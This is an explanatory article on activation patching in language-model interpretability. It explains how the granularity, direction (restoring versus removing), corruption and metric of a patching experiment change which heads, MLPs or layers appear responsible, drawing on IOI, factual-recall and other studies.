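# How the Granularity of Activation Patching Changes Which Components Appear Responsible

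## Activation patching and the choices it requires

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves some of its activations (the numbers it computes along the way), and writes them into a run on a different input. If the output moves towards what the first input produced, the overwritten part carries information that the behaviour depends on. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, and researchers have mostly used it on language models so far.

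Researchers usually conclude from an activation patching experiment where in the model something happens, for example that certain attention heads pick out the right name or that certain layers recall a fact. The location they identify can change depending on how much they overwrite at once and what they overwrite it with.

### What there is to patch

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, begins by splitting text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026), which presents a browser tool for running patching experiments without code. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the network revises that vector layer by layer. The running state at one token position is the residual stream. It is a sum, to which every layer adds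 two terms:

h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the stream after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention, and m(l) is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small two-stage network). The MLP works on each token position separately, while attention moves information only from earlier positions to later ones. The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads. Each head forms a query at the position it writes to, compares it with a key at each position up to that point, and copies the corresponding values in proportion to the match. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

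Because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs, an experimenter can patch the whole sum or only some of its terms. Overwriting the residual stream at one layer and position replaces everything earlier layers have written there, while overwriting one head's output changes a single term. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) also lists finer units: single neurons inside an MLP, learned "features", and the path from one component to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers), and the larger GPT-2 XL has 1,200.

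### The three runs

The standard experiment needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted prompt. The model then runs three times.

1. In the clean run it reads the Eiffel Tower prompt and predicts "Paris". The researcher saves the activations.
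2. In the corrupted run it reads the Colosseum prompt and predicts "Rome". The researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with the value from the clean run. Everything downstream proceeds from the altered value.

If "Paris" becomes more likely in the third run, the component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 state at the token "Tower" into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", which changed the answer from Rome to Paris. Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run in this way tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Patching a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on the original activation.

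The pair of prompts limits which components the experiment can find. Both prompts are in English and concern a landmark's location, so a component that tracks the language or the request for a place does much the same thing in both runs, and patching it changes little. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest other pairs for finding those components: an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt for language, or "in the city of" versus "in the country of" for the attribute the model looks up.

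Researchers learn little from a single patch, so they sweep over layers, heads and positions, and each patch requires another run. Patching each head of GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda describes a shortcut that estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which Nanda estimates reduces the computation 30,000-fold. The shortcut relies on the output responding linearly to each patch, an assumption that holds fairly well for a head's output and badly for the whole residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses refined versions of this shortcut to score all components at once. With exact patching, the number of runs is one reason to start with large units. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and moving to smaller units later, so the coarse result often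 determines where researchers look next.

### Origins and present use

The logic of activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. A standard example, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats a neuron or an attention head as the mediator, the role aspirin has in Pearl's example.

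They studied gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", a model assigned 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find how much of this change passes through one neuron, they used a patched run, in which they left "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it takes under "man", and measured the ratio again. A researcher can observe a network on the same sentence both with and without the treatment, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it.

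Two years later, influential studies applied patching to factual knowledge and to grammar-like tasks, both described below. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues call patching and its derivatives the field's de facto standard for attributing behaviour to components. Work from the same year applies patching to how models choose between software tools, to multiple-choice answering, and, in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, to models that turn images and instructions into actions.

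### Measuring the effect

The simplest metric is how much the probability of "Paris" rises from the corrupted run to the patched run. The logit difference uses logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. It is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, here logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"), and it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares a run's entire prediction, P, with the clean run's prediction, P_clean. It sums P_clean × log(P_clean / P) over all tokens in the vocabulary and is zero when the two predictions match. With this metric, the patching effect is how much the patch reduces the divergence.

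To compare effects across prompts, researchers often rescale them:

normalized effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A value of 0 means that the output is the same as in the corrupted run, and 1 means that it matches the clean run. Values can also fall outside this range. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), corruption lowered GPT-2 XL's probability for the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, averaged over 1,000 factual statements. Restoring one vector, the residual stream at layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The normalized effect is therefore 8.7 / 18.6, or 0.47.

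The choice of metric can change which components appear responsible. Probability grows exponentially with the logits, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs on factual prompts with swapped subjects, the effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Probability also can't fall below zero, so a component that works against the right answer is hard to detect if the corrupted run has already pushed that answer's probability close to zero. The logit difference avoids this problem, but a patch that merely damages the model tends to lower the score of "Rome", which looks like a partial recovery of "Paris". The usual advice is to compute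 several metrics and, where they conflict, to trust the logit difference most.

### Two recurring tasks

In factual recall, the model completes a statement about a subject. For example, it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve the fact while the model processes the subject's last token. They corrupted the prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. Zhang and Nanda re-examined the proposal by swapping subjects, as in the Eiffel Tower example, on 145 pairs of prompts with equal numbers of tokens.

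The other task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should output "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this. The model gives the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of cases. The mean logit difference is 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John". The paper traced most of the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. The circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. The table gives each head as layer.head, counting from zero.

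| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Look back from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, using what the Previous Token heads wrote |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring the signal to the final token and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
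| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" from the final token and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when a researcher ablates the Name Movers |

IOI has become the usual test bed for debates about method because each part of its circuit has a name and a proposed function. But Wang and colleagues identified those parts through patching experiments, which limits the circuit's value as a standard. If another method misses a head, the method may be at fault, or it may be measuring something else.

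### Two ways to corrupt an IOI sentence

One corruption swaps the repeated name, giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". This is an ordinary IOI sentence whose answer is "John", so over many name pairs the average logit difference between the original answer and the other name changes sign, from about 3.55 to −3.55. The other corruption, called an ABC prompt, uses three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". ABC prompts keep the grammar but have no right answer, and the average logit difference between "Mary" and "John" should be about zero.

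Swapping which name is repeated traces the answer's identity and its position in the prompt. ABC prompts remove the repetition, so the experiment also picks up the components that detect it. Nanda patched the residual stream using a swapped pair and found that the decisive information is at the second mention of the subject in early layers, moves to the final token during layers 7 and 8, and stays there. This matches the S-Inhibition heads. But Nanda points out that the result would look the same if heads in those layers carried the subject's name forward and the model worked out the repetition afterwards. A patch of this size can locate the information but can't show what the model computes with it.

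In a finer patch, Wang and colleagues ran the model on clean prompts but replaced the outputs of the four S-Inhibition heads with those the heads produce when the repeated name is swapped. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, which is (−3.16 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55), or about 0.05, on the normalized scale. Patching four of the 144 heads therefore moved the output almost all the way to the corrupted answer.

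They also tried a corruption that swaps the two names in the first clause and leaves the second clause alone, so the answer is "Mary" in both versions. Yet when they patched the S-Inhibition heads' outputs from one version into a run on the other, the logit difference was −0.99, and the model favoured "John". The heads pass on a position as well as a name, and in the patched run that position is wrong. The normalized effect is meaningless here because the clean and corrupted runs have about the same logit difference, which makes the denominator about zero.

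The choice of which tokens to corrupt also affects which individual heads are detected. Zhang and Nanda patched each head separately and counted it as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. When they corrupted only the second mention of the subject, every combination of metric and corruption missed at least two of the three Name Movers. When they instead changed the two names in the first clause, most combinations found all three. They attribute this to the first set-up tracing which name is the answer, while the second traces the values of the names, which are what Name Movers copy.

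### Six choices, seven studies

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) divide the design of a patching experiment into six choices. They wrote the list for circuit tests, in which a researcher removes everything outside the circuit and checks how much of the behaviour remains, but it applies to patching in general.

Granularity here means the set of units into which the researcher divides the model, which may be layers, heads and MLPs, the separate query, key and value inputs of each head, neurons, or learned features. Component type is whether the intervention replaces a node (a unit's whole output), an edge (its contribution to one later unit) or a path running through several units. The replacement value may come from another prompt, or it may be zero, an average or noise. The researcher may patch all token positions or only some.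 Direction is whether the patch restores or removes the behavior being studied.

The last choice is whether to patch the circuit itself or everything outside it. This choice and the direction of patching determine which result counts as success. Removing the circuit from a clean run should destroy the behaviour, while removing everything else should leave it intact. Restoring the circuit in a corrupted run should bring the behaviour back, while restoring everything else should not.

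Miller and colleagues then sorted seven well-known studies by these choices. Three are the studies of gender bias, factual recall and IOI described above. In the other four, Conmy and colleagues (2023) automated the search for circuits with an algorithm called ACDC, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) studied how a model completes the documentation of Python functions, Hanna and colleagues (2023) studied how a model chooses a year later than a given one, and Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied how a model recalls facts about athletes.

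| Study | Units | Component type | Replacement value | Token positions | Direction | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Heads, neurons | Node | Clean prompt | All | Restoring | Circuit |
| Meng and colleagues | Layers | Node | Clean prompt | Specific | Restoring | Circuit |
| Wang and colleagues | Heads | Path to discover, node to evaluate | Mean | Specific | Removing | Everything else |
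| Conmy and colleagues | Heads, MLPs | Edge | Corrupted prompt | All | Removing | Everything else |
| Heimersheim and Janiak | Heads | Node | Clean prompt | Specific to discover, all to evaluate | Restoring | Circuit |
| Hanna and colleagues | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted prompt | All | Removing | Everything else |
| Nanda and colleagues | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted prompt | Specific | Removing | Everything else |

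No two rows match. The two closest pairs both include Hanna and colleagues, whose settings differ from those of Conmy and colleagues only in component type and from those of Nanda and colleagues only in token positions. The sorting also hides some variation. For example, Vig and colleagues overwrote neurons only at the position of the profession word, though their row is marked "all".

The choices also vary together across studies. Every study that uses restoration patches clean activations into the circuit, and every study that uses removal intervenes outside it. If two of these studies disagreed about a model, a reader could not tell which choice caused the disagreement without experiments that vary one choice and hold the others fixed.

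### When two settings disagree

Patching heads and patching neurons gave different results from the start. Vig and colleagues found that the attention heads with the largest effects on gender bias are in the middle layers of GPT-2, while the neurons with the largest effects are in the word embeddings and the first layer. The comparison is imperfect because they tested heads on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun and neurons on sentences like the one about the nurse, but the paper still locates gender bias in two different parts of the model.

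A more recent case holds the prompts fixed. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports patching every attention head and every MLP in two small open models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, while the models choose between software tools. Heads account for 80 to 88% of the total effect. But there are far more heads than MLPs (32 times as many in Qwen), and the average MLP has 1.94 times the effect of the average head in Gemma and 4.19 times in Qwen. Whether attention or the MLPs appear more responsible therefore depends on whether effects are summed by component type or averaged per component.

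All the settings in both cases were defensible. Perhaps the experiments answered different questions. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, follows Miller and colleagues in holding that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task. Or a component's effect may depend so heavily on the state of the rest of the network, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue, that its score describes the combination more than the component itself. Sometimes one setting may simply give a better measurement. These possibilities call for different responses, and the list of components from a single experiment does not distinguish between them. It is therefore unclear what a disagreement between two defensible settings shows about the model.

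## Restoring a component versus removing it

Restoring a component puts its clean activation into the corrupted run, and removing it puts its corrupted activation into the clean run. Many papers call these denoising and noising. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two are not mirror images, even though both swap the same component's activation between the same two prompts. Two very small circuits show why.

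### AND and OR

Suppose components A and B feed a third component, C, and only C reaches the output. A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. If C computes A AND B, it is 1 only when both inputs are 1, whereas if it computes A OR B, it is 1 when at least one input is 1.

| Run | A | B | C under AND | C under OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
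| Corrupted, with A restored | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean, with A removed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under OR, restoring A takes the output from 0 back to 1, while removing A changes nothing, because B is still 1. Under AND, restoring A changes nothing, because B is still 0, while removing A takes the output from 1 to 0. The same goes for B. Restoring or removing C changes the output in both circuits, so someone who only restores will find only C in an AND circuit, and someone who only removes will find only C in an OR circuit.

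In both patched runs one input is 1 and the other is 0, so a given gate produces the same output in each. Restoring A measures how far that output is from the corrupted output, and removing A measures how far it is from the clean output. If C were the sum A + B, both methods would give A an effect of 1.

Heimersheim and Nanda expect real transformers to contain AND structures where components work in series, such as a later head that depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where they work in parallel, such as redundant backup heads. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add a third type, the ADDER gate, which sums its inputs, and work out which inputs an automated circuit search will find. Searching by removal and searching by restoring both recover all the inputs of ADDER gates, but only removal recovers all the inputs of AND gates,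 and only restoring recovers all the inputs of OR gates. Most automated searches use removal. Such a search can discard one input of an OR gate without hurting performance, but it must then keep the other. The resulting circuit performs the task but lacks half of the mechanism, and another run may keep the other half instead.

Chen and colleagues propose running the search once with removal and once with restoring, then comparing the results. A connection that appears only under removal belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only under restoring belongs to an OR gate, and one that appears under both belongs to an ADDER gate. This sorting depends on both searches being equally strict, because if one keeps more connections than the other, some additive connections get misclassified as AND or OR. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, and AND gates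 joined paths for different functions that the task needs.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Heimersheim and Nanda interpret restoring an activation as a test of whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and removing it as a test of whether it is necessary. Neither result implies the other. For example, each input of an OR gate is sufficient but not necessary for a true output, while each input of an AND gate is necessary but not sufficient.

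They illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer then reads both words at that position and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Removal identifies the embeddings of both words, the head and the neuron, since the completion fails if any one of them is removed, while restoring identifies only the neuron.

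This happens partly because the neuron acts as an AND gate that needs both words, and partly because the neuron comes after the head in the network. The neuron's clean activation comes from a run in which the head was also clean, so the restored value includes the head's contribution even though the head itself is still corrupted. Restoring a late component can therefore succeed without restoring any of the earlier components on which it normally depends. A set of activations that restores a behaviour may cover only one stage of the circuit, whereas removal can find components at every stage.

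"Sufficient" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, because the corrupted run already supplies everything that the two prompts share. In the Eiffel Tower example, a restored activation is sufficient to produce "Paris" in a run that already contains an English request for a landmark's location, but it would not be sufficient if the prompt were a recipe.

### The interaction term

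Real components are rarely pure AND or OR gates, so it helps to have a number for how far the two directions differ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive one from causal mediation analysis. Write Y(rest, component) for the output metric, where the first entry is the prompt on which the rest of the network runs and the second is the prompt that supplies the component's activation. The two patching effects are then:

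restoring effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

removing effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

Subtracting the restoring effect from the removing effect leaves a combination of all four runs, which is the interaction:

interaction = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

So the effect of removing a component equals the effect of restoring it plus the interaction. For the AND gate, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, so the effect is 0 under restoring and 1 under removal. For the OR gate, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the effect is 1 under restoring and 0 under removal. The interaction is positive when the component adds more to the output with the rest of the network in its clean state than in its corrupted state, and negative when it adds less.

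The proof's algebra is elementary, and its main point is that restoring a component isolates the effect that travels through it while every route around it stays at its corrupted value. A transformer always has such routes, because the residual stream carries earlier outputs past any head and the other heads in the layer write to the same stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the effect of restoring a component the "pure indirect effect" and the effect of removing it the "natural indirect effect". They object that researchers have interpreted the natural indirect effect as if it were the pure one.

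Their terms follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect in 2001, used that name for what they call the pure effect. "Natural indirect effects" reported in two different papers may therefore come from patching in opposite directions. The word "pure" can also mislead, because the restoring effect is what the component does when everything else is corrupted, and that context is no more neutral than the clean one.

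The total difference between the clean and corrupted outputs is also exactly the sum of the component's pure effect, the effect of changing everything except the component, and the interaction between the two. For the AND gate this gives 0 + 0 + 1, so neither input has any effect on its own and the whole difference comes from the interaction. For the OR gate it gives 1 + 1 − 1.

### When the interaction vanishes

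Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × K

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output from one prompt to the other, and δ_B is the corresponding change in everything that reaches the residual stream by bypassing the component. K measures the curvature of the function that maps the residual stream at that point to the output metric. It is the largest norm of that function's matrix of second derivatives over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs.

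For values between 0 and 1, A AND B equals A × B, and A OR B equals A + B − A × B. The product A × B is the only curved term in either formula, so the interaction between A and B comes entirely from curvature. The interaction equals the product's coefficient, which is +1 for AND and −1 for OR.

The interaction is therefore zero if the component does the same thing on both prompts, or if everything around it does. It is also zero if the effects of the component and its surroundings are additive, as they are when the later layers are linear over the relevant range. The effects should be nearly additive when the two prompts differ very little. As a check, the researchers gradually moved the patched activations of six IOI heads from their clean to their corrupted values, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

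Vig and colleagues found that restoring and removing gave nearly equal effects for attention heads, and assumed no interaction in their framework. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, which differed in a single pronoun. They also found no measurable interaction, for any component on any pair of inputs, in 99 of the 129 models in a standard collection built with Tracr, a compiler that turns small programs into transformers. Researchers use Tracr models to test methods for finding circuits because the right answer is known in advance. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so effects mostly add. These models therefore barely test whether a method can handle the interactions that make restoring differ from removing in a trained network.

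### How far the rankings diverge

To test whether this matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effects of restoring and removing every attention head on five tasks. They used three sizes of GPT-2 and models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They patched each head exactly because the gradient approximation would have introduced its own errors. For each task and model, they then computed the Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings of heads. This correlation is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

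In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word between singular and plural. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corruption swapped the names and 0.509 when it used ABC prompts. The two IOI experiments used the same model, task and heads, so whether direction made much difference depended only on the choice of corrupted prompt. For the task of choosing a later year, the correlation was 0.513.

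The two lowest correlations fell further in larger models, to 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for the later-year task in GPT-2 XL. At those values, a head's rank under removal is almost useless for predicting its rank under restoring.

The rank correlation for gender bias was in between, at 0.603, which is lower than one might expect given the near-equal effects in the original study. A rank correlation counts every change of order, including changes among heads whose effects are all close to zero, so it can be low even where the interactions are small. A low correlation is therefore a reason to look at the individual heads before concluding that two experiments contradict each other.

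### Which heads each direction misranks

The head-by-head results come from running GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI and ABC prompts. The effects below are average changes in the logit difference, and heads are ranked from most helpful (1) to most harmful (144).

| Head | Class | Restoring effect | Rank | Removing effect | Rank | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | 1 | 0.294 | 12 | −2.281 |
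| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name Mover | 0.821 | 3 | 0.378 | 10 | −0.443 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | 4 | 0.113 | 20 | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | 1.214 | 1 | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 19 | 1.082 | 2 | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 | 63 | 0.544 | 5 | 0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.001 | 62 | 0.451 | 7 | 0.451 |
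| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 144 | −1.249 | 144 | 0.365 |

Removal understates the effect of the heads that write the answer. Head 9.9 has by far the largest pure effect in the model, but an interaction of nearly the same size and opposite sign cancels most of it, so its removal score is 0.294. The distortion is worse for head 9.6, which ranks second from the top under restoring but third from the bottom under removal, just above the two Negative Name Movers. An experimenter who only removed heads would therefore count a Name Mover among the three most harmful heads in GPT-2 small. The four Backup Name Movers that most resemble Name Movers also rank lower under removal, falling from 4–12 to 15–128.

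Restoring misses most of the heads that determine which name to discard. All nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads rank in the top 26 under removal, but only one of them, head 5.5, does under restoring. The cutoff is 26 because the published circuit has 26 heads. The most extreme case is S-Inhibition head 8.6, which ranks first under removal and 133rd under restoring.

The ABC prompts probably account for much of this. Neither "Mary" nor "John" occurs in the corrupted prompt. Restoring a Name Mover's output puts "Mary" directly into the run. Restoring a Duplicate Token head's output adds only the information that some name has occurred twice. It cannot favour "Mary" over "John", because the only names available to the later heads are Gary, Nora and Naomi. The clean run contains both names, and without the repetition signal the later heads select the correct one less reliably.

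Restoring and removing components can produce similar rankings because both methods miss the same heads, so agreement between them is a poor reason to choose a set of prompts. In the IOI results with swapped names, the interactions nearly disappear and the two rankings match well, but both leave all four Induction heads out of the top 26. One of these, head 5.5, ranks second under removal with ABC prompts.

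The effects also vary a good deal between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompt pairs is larger than its mean. The averages are precise because there are 1,000 pairs, but a head's score on any one sentence can be quite different from its average.

### Why removing an important head can cost so little

A common explanation for low scores under removal is self-repair, in which other components compensate when a researcher disables one. Heimersheim and Nanda note that this compensation is usually partial. In one earlier study it made up about 70% of the loss, so the original component still had a measurable effect, but a much smaller one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components were already opposing the head before it was removed, and that removing it merely releases this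 opposition rather than triggering a response to damage, as the term "self-repair" suggests.

They tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set the signal in these core neurons to a series of levels instead of deleting it. A level of +1 was the normal signal, 0 was the midpoint between the signals for a true and a false statement, and −1 was the signal for the opposite statement. At each level, they measured how much individual units later in the model contributed to the verdict.

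If a unit switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then rise, whereas the contribution of a unit that always opposes the core would follow a straight line. Of 81 downstream units, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call the units with negative slopes counterweights. Lines fitted at three levels also predicted the contributions at levels in between fairly well. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because the researchers had selected units whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

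This explains why removing a head can lower the output by less than the head writes to it, but it does not by itself explain why restoring the head gives a different result. If a counterweight responds strictly in proportion to the head's signal, regardless of what the rest of the network is doing, then restoring the head also restores the opposition, and removing and restoring the head have the same reduced effect. This is the linear case, in which the interaction is zero. The gap between 2.575 and 0.294 for head 9.9 must come from responses that depend on the rest of the network.

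### Every patch flips the output and no ablation does

The two kinds of experiment can disagree even without curvature or self-repair. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, considers an idealized network whose decision is the sign of the sum of its components' contributions. Patching replaces one component's contribution with its value on another input, while ablation here deletes the contribution by editing the weights. Khemais proves that, for any number of components from two up, there are cases in which every single patch flips the decision and no single ablation does.

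In the case of two components, each contributes −0.5 on the input under study, so the total is −1 and the decision is negative. On the other input, each contributes +1, so the total is 2 and the decision is positive. Patching one component with its value from the other input gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which flips the decision. Deleting it instead gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the decision stays negative. Patching moves the total by the difference between the component's values on the two inputs (here 1.5), while deletion moves it only by the component's own value on the input under study (0.5). In general, either change can be the larger one.

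This disagreement arises partly because a deleted component contributes zero, while a patched one contributes its value from another input. It also depends on treating the output as a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the experimenter patches in the opposite direction, from the negative input into the positive one. The total again moves by 1.5, from 2 to 0.5, but the decision stays positive. The effect is the same size in both directions on a continuous scale, but if researchers check only whether the decision flips, the component counts as sufficient but unnecessary, like one input to an OR gate. Scoring patches by accuracy or by the top answer can therefore create a disagreement that would not appear in the logit difference.

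Khemais found the same pattern in a small transformer trained to look up values by key. A marker in the prompt indicated whether the model should take the displayed key literally or decode it first. Patching the output of the first MLP layer moved the result slightly past the target, with a median normalized effect of 1.043 over 20 pairs, and changed the top answer in 85% of cases. After Khemais deleted the corresponding directions from the weights, the model still answered 57% of the inputs correctly. Researchers using only ablation might therefore have dismissed a layer that patching would have identified as decisive.

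### A layer that can do the task but need not

The reason for the disagreement is fairly clear in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* by Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), who trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a five-symbol string. Four solved examples in the prompt showed which rule applied. Some models trained mostly on copy-last examples at first, and the data then shifted gradually to an even mixture. Others trained on an even mixture throughout.

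In the models with the uneven start, replacing the second layer's attention output with its average reduced accuracy on copy-first to 2.06% but left copy-last at 99.1%. By this test, copy-last does not depend on the layer. However, restoring the layer's keys and values in runs where the examples in the prompt showed the wrong rule recovered 100% of the lost accuracy on copy-last.

Bruijns and colleagues explain that the first layer's attention already writes the copy-last answer into the residual stream, where the second layer's MLP reads it. The second layer's attention could also solve the task, but the model does not depend on it. Restoring only the input to that MLP recovers 89.3% of the accuracy, which fits an OR gate in a trained network, where either of two routes can produce the answer.

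Only 22 of the 100 evenly trained models learned both tasks well enough for the analysis. In these models, removing the second layer's attention reduced accuracy to 51.9% on copy-first and 42.9% on copy-last. Restoring its keys alone recovered more than 99% on both, and restoring the input to the MLP recovered almost nothing. Both methods identify the same component here because there is only one route. Models with the same architecture, trained on the same two tasks, can therefore differ in whether removal and restoration give the same result. However, the removal experiments used an average as the replacement value and the restoration experiments used a value from another prompt, so the comparison changes the replacement value as well as whether a component is removed or restored.

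### Layers of greatest necessity and greatest restorability

In a sweep over layers, removing a component can do the most damage at one layer while restoring it helps most at another. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied a transformer that predicts a missing value in a table from the other rows. The version they used has 18 layers, each with three heads in the attention that compares columns. On a task where the target was a × b + c, ablating head 2 did the most damage in layer 0, at 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the effect of any other head. Restoring head 2 helped most in layer 6. For heads 0 and 1, both effects peaked in layers 12 and 13.

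The results were different on a harder task, in which the target was the square of the sum of 50 columns. The peak for ablating head 2 moved to layer 16, with a second peak almost as high in layer 0. Ablating and restoring had agreed on head 0, but now ablating it had the largest effect in layer 15, while restoring it produced the largest recovery in layer 5. For heads 1 and 2, the largest effects of restoring were negative (−25.5% in layer 17 and −18.5% in layer 13), so inserting the clean activation pushed the prediction further from the clean result. Gupta and colleagues suggest that by those layers the rest of the corrupted run has diverged too far for a clean activation to fit into it.

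The head the model can least do without is different from the head that best restores its output, as one would expect if early heads supply something that many later components use. A coarser patch would have hidden this difference, because restoring the whole residual stream on the first task recovered about 100% of the prediction at every layer. Head 2 in layer 0 and head 2 in layer 6 are separate components that share a number. These results are tentative because both datasets are synthetic and two tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

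### Whether either direction finds what is responsible

In ordinary use, calling something responsible for an outcome often means that the outcome would not have happened without it. Removing a component tests this, but the test fails when components are redundant. If two components are each sufficient for a behaviour, removing either one alone leaves the behaviour intact, so neither appears responsible even though the model may be using both. Restoring a component tests whether it can produce the behaviour. This test fails when components must work together, and Bruijns and colleagues show that it can also make a layer appear responsible when the model does not need it.

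The scores also cannot be read as shares of responsibility, because they can add up to more than the total effect. In the AND circuit, removing A alone has an effect of 1, and so does removing B alone, although the whole difference between the prompts is only 1. In the OR circuit, the same happens when each component is restored alone. Measuring the components' joint effect requires patching them together.

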